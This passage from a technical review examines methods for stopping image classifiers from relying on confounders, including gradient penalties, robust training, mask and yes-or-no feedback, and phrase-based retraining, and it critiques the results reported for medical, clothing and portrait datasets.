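Changing the images may also affect a classifier's behaviour more than changing its explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing against photographic backgrounds. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy on unconfounded images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Methods that constrained the attribution maps gained at most 1.6 points, although they changed the maps far more. The advantage of training on the clothing-only copies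 was smaller and less reliable when the confounder was a colour cast, because the cast remained on the clothing.

### Why a gradient penalty works only locally

The two-weight model makes the gradient penalty look better than it is. The slope of its score is the same everywhere, so a small slope at the training images means a small slope at all images. A neural network's slope can vary from place to place. Suppose the confounder input s, which is always 3 or −3 in training, adds this amount to the score:

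10 × (27s − s³) / 54

The slope of this curve is 10 × (27 − 3s²) / 54, which is zero at s = 3 and s = −3, so the penalty is zero on every training image, however large λ is. But the curve still adds 10 to the score at s = 3 and subtracts 10 at s = −3. With a core weight of 1, the margin on a conflicting image is 1 − 10 = −9.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in a small network that classified points on a plane. They trained it with a penalty for using the points' vertical position. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical near every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved elsewhere, so the network still used vertical position there. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened the boundary.

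Such smoothing also weakens the network's response to the core feature. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models for smooth curves. Even if the gradient for the confounder is zero at every training point, the output still changes with the confounder elsewhere, and this change is small only when the whole function is very smooth. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) reports a similar problem in two-layer networks, where a constraint imposed through a penalty did not carry over well to new data.

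### Training against the worst change

Heo and colleagues' solution is to change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss(x) + α × (largest loss(x + ε ⊙ m) over all ε between −κ and κ)

The mask m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the change ε affects only the marked region. κ limits how much each pixel can change, and α weights the second term. In effect, each training step uses a new counterexample, the most damaging one the program can find.

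With κ = 6, the program can change the confounder input from 3 to −3, and the curve with zero slope at the training images then has a large loss. In the two-weight model with α = 1, the best confounder weight is exactly zero, because any positive weight raises the loss on the altered copy by more than it lowers the loss on the original. A κ of 1 would be too small, because the input would only fall from 3 to 2, the image would stay aligned, and a positive confounder weight would still lower both loss terms.

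Finding the worst change exactly is usually impossible in a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random changes. The second follows gradients to search for a bad change, but may miss the worst one. The third computes a range certain to contain every possible output, but this range becomes too wide to be useful in large networks.

All three work less well when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues show this for random changes, using a linear model. The model has one relevant input, with noise of variance 1/K, and D irrelevant inputs, each equal to the target. After training, the relevant input has weight K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant inputs but only 0.01 with 990, so many small weights on the confounder can together account for almost the whole prediction.

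The team therefore combined robust training with the gradient penalty. They report 20 to 90 per cent fewer errors than the previous best method across their tests. The table compares worst-group accuracy on three tasks between the better of two earlier penalties (input gradients and contextual decomposition) and the better of two combined versions.

| Task (marked region) | Earlier penalty | Combined method | Reduction in errors |
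|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (half of the image, which gives away the answer) | 46.2% | 95.8% | 92% |
| Diseased leaves | 68.2% | 80.1% | 37% |
| Skin cancer (coloured patch) | 60.9% | 67.5% | 17% |

The improvement was largest on the artificial task, where the gradient penalty had made the network less sensitive to both the misleading half of the image and the digit. Robust training had preserved more of the response to the digit but had not fully suppressed the response to the misleading half, so each method made up for a weakness of the other. The researchers had no leaf images from outside the laboratory, so they tested on ordinary images with the background replaced by a uniform colour. This measures reliance on that background but not performance in a field.

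Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, merge the two ideas into one term. They penalise the largest gradient in the marked region that occurs anywhere within a distance ε of the training image:

loss(x) + λ × (largest ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖ over all ξ shorter than ε)

Here f is the network's output and ξ is the change to the marked pixels. The curve from the earlier example has zero slope at s = 3 but a slope of about 2.8 at s = 2 and 5 at s = 0, so this penalty would detect it. If the slope stays below some value δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the marked pixels by up to ε cannot change the output by more than δ × ε.

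Ghitu and colleagues report about 20 per cent fewer misclassified test images than with the best earlier methods, including the combined one. They also removed masks from increasing numbers of training images. On digits with a misleading patch, the version that computes a guaranteed bound kept its worst-group accuracy and failed only when no image had a mask.

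## Does correcting the explanations correct the behaviour?

Researchers check whether a correction changed the classifier's behaviour by measuring accuracy on images where the confounder no longer predicts the class. They check the explanations by measuring how strongly attribution maps highlight the confounder or the core feature. Feedback on explanations usually improves both behaviour and explanations on small artificial images, but on medical images one often improves without the other.

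### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues ran six correction methods on the same three datasets. Four of the methods penalise a measure of importance in the marked region: input gradients, Grad-CAM maps, influence functions or contextual decomposition. The fifth is a version of HINT that rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map matches a mask of the object. The sixth adds counterexamples, as CAIPI does. All the feedback came from stored masks rather than from a person.

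Two of the datasets are artificial: DecoyMNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and DecoyFMNIST, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. In both, every image has a grey square, 4 by 4 pixels, in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the class in the training images but is random in the test images. The third dataset, ISIC19, has about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, and the task is to separate cancers from benign lesions. Its known confounder is the coloured patch beside many of the benign lesions. The main test set leaves out the images with patches.

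The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Standard | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
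| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

A rule that used only the shade would be right on about 10 per cent of the artificial test images, so the networks with standard training must have used the object as well. If the networks followed the shade on some images and the object on the rest, the scores imply that they followed the shade on about 22 per cent of the digit images and 39 per cent of the clothing images.

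All six methods recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digits. On the clothing, the gradient penalty, the influence-function penalty and the counterexamples restored accuracy to roughly that of a network trained without squares. Two other penalties recovered at most about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and the reward recovered none. No method improved accuracy on the skin images.

### What happened to the maps

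Friedrich and colleagues also introduced a wrong-reason score, which is the share of the confounder's pixels that are active in an attribution map. To calculate it, a program scales the map's positive values to between 0 and 1 and counts a pixel as active if its value is above a threshold, such as the average over all the test maps. Each grey square has 16 pixels, so a score of 25 per cent means that four of them are active.

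| Training | Digits: gradients | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Clothing: gradients | Clothing: Grad-CAM | Clothing: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Influence-function penalty | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
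| Contextual decomposition penalty | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Reward (HINT) | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

The gradient and Grad-CAM penalties worked best on the kind of map they penalised. The gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero on both datasets, but LIME still marked about five of the square's 16 pixels as active on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method.

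It is less clear that the network still relied on the square. It classified the digits as accurately as a network trained on images without squares, so the square's shade must rarely have changed its answer. LIME may highlight some squares that do not affect the answer. The comparison does not include wrong-reason scores for the network trained without squares, which would have shown how often this happens.

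The results for HINT are harder to reconcile with the idea that better maps mean better behaviour. On the digits, its accuracy rose from 78.9 to 96.6 per cent while its Grad-CAM score got worse, even though HINT trains the Grad-CAM maps. On the clothing, its Grad-CAM score improved from 34.8 to 27.8 per cent but its accuracy did not change.

The maps could also mislead a human viewer. Friedrich and colleagues inspected 200 random maps for each combination of training method and map type. In their digit example, the Grad-CAM map of the uncorrected network did not highlight the square, although test accuracy showed the network was using it.

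If each penalty mainly improves its own kind of map, an obvious response is to use several at once. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL is explanatory interactive learning), tried this on the digits. Combining the gradient, Grad-CAM and influence-function penalties gave scores of 0.0 per cent for gradients, 3.5 for Grad-CAM and 27.9 for LIME. Accuracy was 98.3 per cent, slightly below the 98.8 per cent from the gradient penalty alone. The extra penalties therefore improved the maps but not the behaviour, although accuracy had almost no room to rise.

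### Why accuracy on the skin images did not rise

On the skin images, the Grad-CAM penalty lowered its own wrong-reason score from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback can improve explanations without improving accuracy. But the test set may have been unable to show an improvement in behaviour.

A supplementary experiment used two test sets that contained the same cancers but differed in whether the benign lesions had patches.

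| Training | Wrong-reason score, gradients | Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | Wrong-reason score, LIME | Accuracy, patches on benign images | Accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 94.2% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% | 94.5% | 80.3% |
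| Contextual decomposition penalty | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| Reward (HINT) | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% | 92.8% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 92.6% | 87.5% |

Every network did better when the benign lesions had patches. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the networks still used the patches to some extent. That is plausible, but benign lesions with patches may be easier to recognise for some other reason, and the two sets may contain different proportions of benign images.

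If a network treats a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign and otherwise judges the lesion itself, removing that rule would lower accuracy on images with patches and might not change it on the others. The Grad-CAM penalty produced this pattern: accuracy fell by 0.7 points on images with patches and did not change on the others, although a fall this small is weak evidence. The gradient penalty halved the network's wrong-reason score, but the accuracy gap between the two test sets widened from 4.6 to 6.1 points. If the gap does measure reliance on patches, that network relied on them at least as much as before.

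Neither set has a conflicting image, which here would be a photograph of a cancer with a patch beside it. A direct test of the rule would have been to paste patches onto photographs of cancers and count how many answers changed to "benign".

After the gradient penalty was applied, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which Friedrich and colleagues suspect are another confounder. A test set without patches could therefore still contain a confounder.

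### Misplaced, partial, scarce and late feedback

A real person will sometimes mark the wrong place or only part of the confounder. Friedrich and colleagues simulated both mistakes on the artificial images. The misplaced masks covered a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the object and the square. The partial masks covered half of the correct region. The table gives the percentage-point change in test accuracy compared with standard training.

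| Method | Digits: misplaced | Digits: half | Digits: correct | Clothing: misplaced | Clothing: half | Clothing: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
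| Reward (HINT) | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

With contextual decomposition, misplaced masks produced almost the whole gain on the digits and two thirds of the gain on the clothing, even though they contain no information about the confounder. Most of that method's success here evidently did not depend on the information in the masks. Shrestha and colleagues had attributed a similar gain from random maps to a general disturbance of training. That could have happened here too, since the chosen penalty weight was one million. Friedrich and colleagues also report gains of 3.5 and 6.0 points for this method with empty masks, but the variation between runs was larger than the gains.

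Misplaced masks did serious harm when used with the influence-function penalty. Its results varied widely between runs, and Friedrich and colleagues think training sometimes failed and left the model guessing.

They describe half masks as nearly as good as correct ones, but this is true only for some methods. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit with half masks, because a copy with half the square randomised still shows the original shade in the other half. The gradient penalty did much better. It is not obvious why, since a grey square has a single shade and one might expect the unmarked half to remain usable.

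On the clothing images, HINT gained 21 points with half masks and nothing with the full, correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the confounder, but the gain with half masks does not fit that explanation well. Poor settings could instead explain why the full masks did not help.

The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks, in a training set of 60,000 images, to overcome the confounder. Counterexamples needed considerably more. The masks were correct and the images were chosen at random, but all of those images contained the confounder. If a confounder appeared in only a few images, a person would have to find them first.

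In practice, people usually discover a confounding rule after training, so Friedrich and colleagues also ran standard training for 50 epochs before switching the feedback on. Test accuracy recovered with four of the six methods. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell sharply and then rose sharply, which the researchers think better settings would avoid. Accuracy did not recover with the influence-function and contextual decomposition penalties, although both had worked when applied from the start.

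### Marking the wrong region or the right one

HINT's failure on the clothing raises the question of whether people should mark what a classifier should use or what it should ignore. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared the two in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, using Grad-CAM maps and simulated masks on clothing images with added squares. In one version the square was in a random corner, and in the other its position depended on the class. They measured the maps with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two regions share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 means a perfect match.

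| Position of the square | Feedback | Map's overlap with clothing | Map's overlap with square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.65% |
| Random | Right region | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.20% |
| Random | Wrong region | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.53% |
| Depends on class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.00% |
| Depends on class | Right region | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.50% |
| Depends on class | Wrong region | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.21% |

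Marking the square gave 0.3 and 1.7 points higher accuracy than marking the clothing, and much better overlap with the clothing. But both kinds of feedback made the classifier less accurate than it was without feedback.

The untreated network may have needed little correction, since its maps hardly overlapped the square and its accuracy was close to the 89.1 per cent that Friedrich and colleagues' network reached on clothing without squares. Hagos and colleagues do not state whether the squares were still linked to the class in the test images. If they were, a fall in accuracy could be a sign that the feedback had worked. The researchers consider the better maps worth the lost accuracy, which makes sense only if the maps indicate a better rule.

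The follow-up by Friedrich and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback together, combining HINT's reward with the gradient penalty. Accuracy was 89.4 per cent on the clothing, the same as with the gradient penalty alone, and 94.4 per cent on the digits, worse than with either method by itself. Adding the reward did not improve accuracy in this comparison, although some combinations improved the maps.

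### The same question on chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues began by assuming that a network which generalises well would have maps focused on the right anatomy. They tested this with masks of the relevant region, treating everything outside as irrelevant. Besides the gradient penalty, they tried four methods:

- Masked training uses only copies of the images in which the pixels outside the region have been shuffled.
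- ActDiff shows the network both the full image and the shuffled copy, and penalises differences between its internal representations of the two.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those representations apart, while the first network learns to make that impossible.
- GradMask resembles the gradient penalty but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

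On the artificial images of crosses, networks given standard training had followed the box in the corner, but those trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or masked training all learned to count the crosses. Training with GradMask or the gradient penalty was erratic and worked less well, but it did stop the network from following the box. Training runs with better maps also had better test scores, except under masked training, where the networks generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

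The team reused the two X-ray tasks, enlarged heart with image source as the confounder and pneumonia with view as the confounder, and again reversed the link between confounder and condition in the test images. The heart mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the pneumonia masks were boxes that experts had drawn. The overlap below is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. The maps use integrated gradients, which add up the input gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

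| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Across all the training runs on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps but only slightly improved the AUC. Masked training had the highest AUC, though it changed the overlap only a little. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but lowered the overlap from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best overlap on plain input gradients, 0.17 against 0.10 for standard training, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

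The poor results for the gradient penalty are little evidence of what a strong penalty would do. When searching for good settings, the team chose the smallest penalty weight in its range, 0.0001, for both tasks, so the penalty was almost switched off.

ActDiff's success on pneumonia is also hard to interpret. When Viviano and colleagues widened the hyperparameter search, the AUC rose slightly to 0.71 with a penalty weight of about 10⁻¹². They suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect on this dataset. But the chosen learning rate was also almost 600 times lower than for standard training, which might explain much of the gain. A run with random boxes would have shown whether the experts' boxes mattered.

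The corrections sometimes reduced performance when there was no confounder to remove. When the hospital and the diagnosis were unlinked, standard training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, while ActDiff reached only 0.63. The wider search brought ActDiff back to 0.93 by making the penalty negligible. On the pneumonia task, also without a link, ActDiff scored about 0.60 in both searches, compared with 0.76 for standard training.

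### Why maps and behaviour come apart

One reason is that a confounder may be spread across the image. When Viviano and colleagues averaged the X-rays from each view, the lungs, shoulders and torso all differed between views. A box around diseased lung tissue therefore still contains clues to the view, and a network that looks only inside the box can keep using them.

An extension of the two-weight model shows this. Suppose the confounder supplies two inputs, one inside the marked region and one outside, each equal to 3y, while the core input is y. A strong penalty on the outside input reduces its weight to zero. This leaves the original model, which misclassifies every conflicting image even though its attribution map now lies entirely within the marked region.

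The opposite can also happen, because a filter that a network learned inside the mask may also respond to something outside it. Viviano and colleagues think this is probably why maps kept highlighting irrelevant regions. In the crosses example, suppose a network adds up lines, so that each cross adds 2 to the score and the box adds 1 in either corner. One cross plus the box scores 3 and two crosses plus the box score 5, so a threshold of 4 separates them. A map would correctly show that the box contributed to the score, but moving the box to the other corner would not change the answer.

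Another possibility is that the maps are poor measures of what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, a second group with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermarks. The first group learned a confounding rule. Their AUC was 0.92 on images watermarked in the same proportions as the training set and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

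The team then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the average for the image. With a watermark present, the area typically received about twice the average, whichever images the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been linked to the class or evenly spread in training explained at most 3 per cent. The measure was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

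Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to conspicuous parts of an image. They found much the same with brightness, a confounder that has no location. Networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. For four of the five methods, the importance given to brightness depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on how the network had been trained.

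This study affects how to interpret the older results, because a map that still highlights the confounder after a correction is weak evidence that the rule survived. The map might highlight the same region in a network that never had the rule. This conclusion applies most directly to Viviano and colleagues' maps, since integrated gradients were among the five methods Clark and colleagues tested. It is less certain for the wrong-reason scores, because they did not test plain input gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a contribution was positive or negative, which some maps show.

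The overlap score can add a further error, because a map and a mask can overlap by chance. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of networks that read heart ultrasound, points out that medical imaging researchers do not normally correct for this. If a mask covers half of an image and a map highlights a random half, they share a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters, so the overlap is 0.33. If each covers a tenth, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05. If the pneumonia boxes were roughly that size, all the overlaps in the table were close to chance, and differences of a few hundredths mean little.

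These explanations are compatible. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their X-ray datasets were small, with 5,542 and 2,696 training images, and that they tested only large changes in the confounder. Their results show that a better map does not guarantee better behaviour, but not that the two are unrelated in general.

### A test on photographs of people

More recent work has applied these methods to ordinary photographs. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, selected 1,830 photographs of single people and labelled each person as male or female. Networks can learn to use the surroundings for this task, so the feedback marked everything outside the person as irrelevant. The masks used for this feedback again came from stored annotations. The researchers tested counterexamples, a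 penalty on the explanation and a combination of the two, in 22 settings.

Most settings improved the maps and reduced accuracy. Counterexamples with five copies per image gave the best overlap with the person, raising the Dice score from 0.316 to 0.502, while accuracy fell from 74.6 to 66.1 per cent. Across the 22 settings, the correlation between the Dice score and accuracy was only about 0.19.

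Only two settings beat the original accuracy, and the better one, with one counterexample per image, reached 75.4 per cent. Satriani and colleagues report a test set of 257 photographs, but the accuracies for standard training and counterexamples are all multiples of 1/118, and their stated splits leave 118 photographs unaccounted for. If those were the test images, the better setting classified only one more photograph correctly than the original model did.

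Satriani and colleagues also argue that feedback made the classifiers fairer, because errors were split more evenly between men and women. In the setting with the best maps, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8 to 52.0 per cent. But the split became more even as the classifier got worse for both groups. Misclassified women rose from about 14 to about 18 per 100 test photographs, and misclassified men from about 12 to about 16.

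The study does not show whether feedback removed a confounding rule. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the surroundings probably still helped predict the label, and a classifier could lose accuracy simply because it stopped using them. The masks also included clothing, one of the most likely confounders, so the classifier was still allowed to use it. A test on images that conflict with the confounding rule, such as women in settings where the training photographs mostly show men, would have been more informative.

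### Choosing the strength of a correction

The accuracy gains on artificial images are also close to a best case, because Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the ones with the highest accuracy on test images whose squares had random shades. Someone correcting a real classifier may have no such images.

In the main experiments by Viviano and colleagues, the validation images had the reversed link, so the researchers could choose settings that worked against the confounder. To measure how much this mattered, they repeated the X-ray experiments with the training link in the validation images too. They could not use these images to find a good penalty weight, so they set every weight to 1 and kept the other settings from the main experiments.

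| Training | Heart: validation AUC | Heart: test AUC | Pneumonia: validation AUC | Pneumonia: test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

On pneumonia, every method scored below 0.5 on the test images, including ActDiff, which had reached 0.68 in the main experiment. Masked training did best on both tasks and has no penalty weight to choose. But on pneumonia it had by far the lowest validation score, so a builder comparing these networks on validation images would have rejected it.

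Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation images from a different environment, such as another hospital, where many background features are likely to differ. The builder does not need to know what the confounder is, but enough of the new images have to break its link with the class, because Delzer and Bender found that tuning is unreliable when only a few validation images conflict with the confounder.

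## Can people correct a classifier with yes-or-no answers, sentences or concepts?

People can correct some confounding rules with very little effort if a program shows them useful evidence and asks a question they can answer. To draw a mask, a person has to outline the confounder in each image. A yes-or-no answer about an attribution map or a counterfactual image takes seconds, and one sentence can apply to a whole class. Several studies of these easier kinds of feedback used real people, unlike most experiments with masks. But it is often unclear how much of the improvement came from people's answers and how much from the retraining.

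### Yes-or-no answers about maps and neurons

The largest of these studies, by Lee, Payani and Chau, tested *CRAYON*, a method first described in 2023 in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers with Simple Yes-no Feedback*. They collected answers from 2,875 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The classifier had to recognise smiles in portraits from CelebA. In the training images, most people with black hair smiled and most people with blond hair did not, so hair colour was the confounder.

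Participants saw each training image with the areas of high Grad-CAM attribution visible and the rest faded out. They answered whether they could tell if the person was smiling. Because people can tell this from a mouth alone but not from hair alone, participants did not need to know that hair colour was the confounder, or even what an attribution map is.

Three people judged each image. The researchers counted a map as relevant if all three answered yes and irrelevant if at least two answered no, and ignored it otherwise. They required only two no answers because some participants answered yes whenever any part of the face, such as the forehead, was visible.

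The answers enter training through two penalties:

loss = prediction loss + α × Σ M′ × (1 − M) over relevant maps + β × Σ M′ × M over irrelevant maps

M is the original map, M′ is the network's map during retraining, and each sum is over all pixels. A "no" penalises attribution where the original map was high, and a "yes" penalises it where the original map was low. Suppose an image shows hair, a mouth and a wall, and the original map lies entirely on the hair. A "no" then penalises attribution to the hair, but not to the wall or the mouth. If the original map lies entirely on the mouth instead, a "yes" penalises attribution to both the hair and the wall.

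This may explain why the "yes" answers helped more. In a test with computer-generated answers, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.3 per cent to 42.8 per cent with the "no" penalty alone, 62.1 per cent with the "yes" penalty alone and 74.4 per cent with both. The comparison was uneven, since α was 10,000 and β was 100. The "yes" penalty in effect marks everything outside the right region as wrong, so the result may not contradict Hagos and colleagues, who got better results from marking the wrong region than the right one.

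A second version of CRAYON collects feedback on neurons. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, a program cut out three image patches that strongly activated it. One participant per patch said whether the patch indicated a smile. The researchers deleted every neuron that did not get three yes answers, then retrained the last layer.

| Training | Maps or neurons judged | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
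|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 32.6% | 73.7% |
| Standard, for longer | 0 | 32.9% | 73.0% |
| Neurons | 2,048 | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| Maps | 20,200 | 82.3% | 89.8% |
| Maps, 5% of the images | 1,000 | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| Neurons and maps | 22,248 | 87.5% | 90.4% |

Using both kinds of answer raised worst-group accuracy by 54.88 points. That took about 67,000 answers, or 23 per participant, but 3,000 answers about 1,000 maps were enough for most of the gain.

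Three methods without human feedback reached at most 37.8 per cent. Two of them search the classifier's training errors for conflicting images, but this classifier misclassified only 12 of 20,200 training images. People could still see that a map highlighted the hair even when the classifier answered correctly.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 41 points to 3, so hair colour had little effect on accuracy. Deleting neurons alone left a gap of 18 points, probably because the neurons that participants kept still carried some information about hair.

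The main results do not include a run with random answers, so they do not show how much of the gain depended on what people said. The smile task also suited feedback about location, because CelebA aligns its faces and the mouth is always in roughly the same place, away from most of the hair. Lee, Payani and Chau again used computer-generated answers on Waterbirds, where the combined method raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3 to 60.8 per cent. This beat bounding boxes around the birds (51.3 per cent) and the gradient penalty with full masks (41.0 per cent), but the method still made many more errors than on the smile task.

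### A sentence about the errors

A yes-or-no answer applies to one image or neuron at a time. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe a classifier's errors in words, so that one phrase could apply to every training image in a class.

The user sees held-out images of one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". For waterbirds, a good answer might be "forest". A program scores how well each image matches the phrase using CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same way so that they can be compared. It then shows which images match and gives the phrase an error score:

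error score = 2 × (A − 0.5)

A is the average of the share of errors that match the phrase and the share of correct answers that do not. If "forest" matches 80 per cent of the errors and 30 per cent of the correct answers, A is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75 and the score is 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for a useless phrase to 1 for a perfect one. The user can keep trying other phrases.

The program retrains only the last layer of the network. It uses the best phrase to split the training images of that class into those that match and those that do not, then minimises the larger of the two average losses. When the classifier does worse on the few waterbirds in forests, they therefore count as much as the many on water.

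The researchers recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience, and did not require them to know machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task.

| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | Hair colour: worst group | Hair colour: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
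| Standard, classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Phrases, mean over participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Phrases, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group label for every training image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best participant spent a few minutes on phrases that worked about as well as labelling every training image by group. The typical participant's phrases helped much less on Waterbirds, raising worst-group accuracy by 6 points but lowering average accuracy by 12.

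These figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use each participant's best phrase as measured by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. A real user would not have those labels and would have to rely on the error score.

Blond people are a minority in CelebA, and on the hair-colour task, weighting the two classes equally gave about two thirds of the improvement without any phrase. The participants' best phrases included "men", which describes the known minority group, but also "pink", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". Results varied little between participants, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so phrases unrelated to gender must often have worked nearly as well. Retraining with random words would have been a useful comparison.

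Participants also noticed that the classifier often got "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair wrong. Lee, Lam and colleagues describe these as previously unknown spurious correlations, but dark blond hair may simply be hard to classify. Comparing a classifier's right and wrong answers shows where it fails, but a confounder is only one possible reason for those failures.

For ImageNet, the researchers wrote the phrases themselves, with keyword suggestions from a program. They found 31 groups of images on which a classifier did badly, including sliding doors on cars and bighorn sheep on rocky hillsides. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1 to 28.7 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

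Some participants wrote phrases that were too general or merely described the class, and some noticed only large, obvious objects. The phrases also depend on CLIP, which handles specialised images such as medical scans poorly, so an expert's accurate description might not pick out the right images. If almost none of the held-out images are conflicting, the user has few relevant errors to compare.

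### Removing concepts

Clarify infers the confounder from errors, whereas a concept bottleneck model lists the features it uses. Its concept extractor scores each image for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and a second part, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into a class. A person can read the list and mark the concepts that should not matter.

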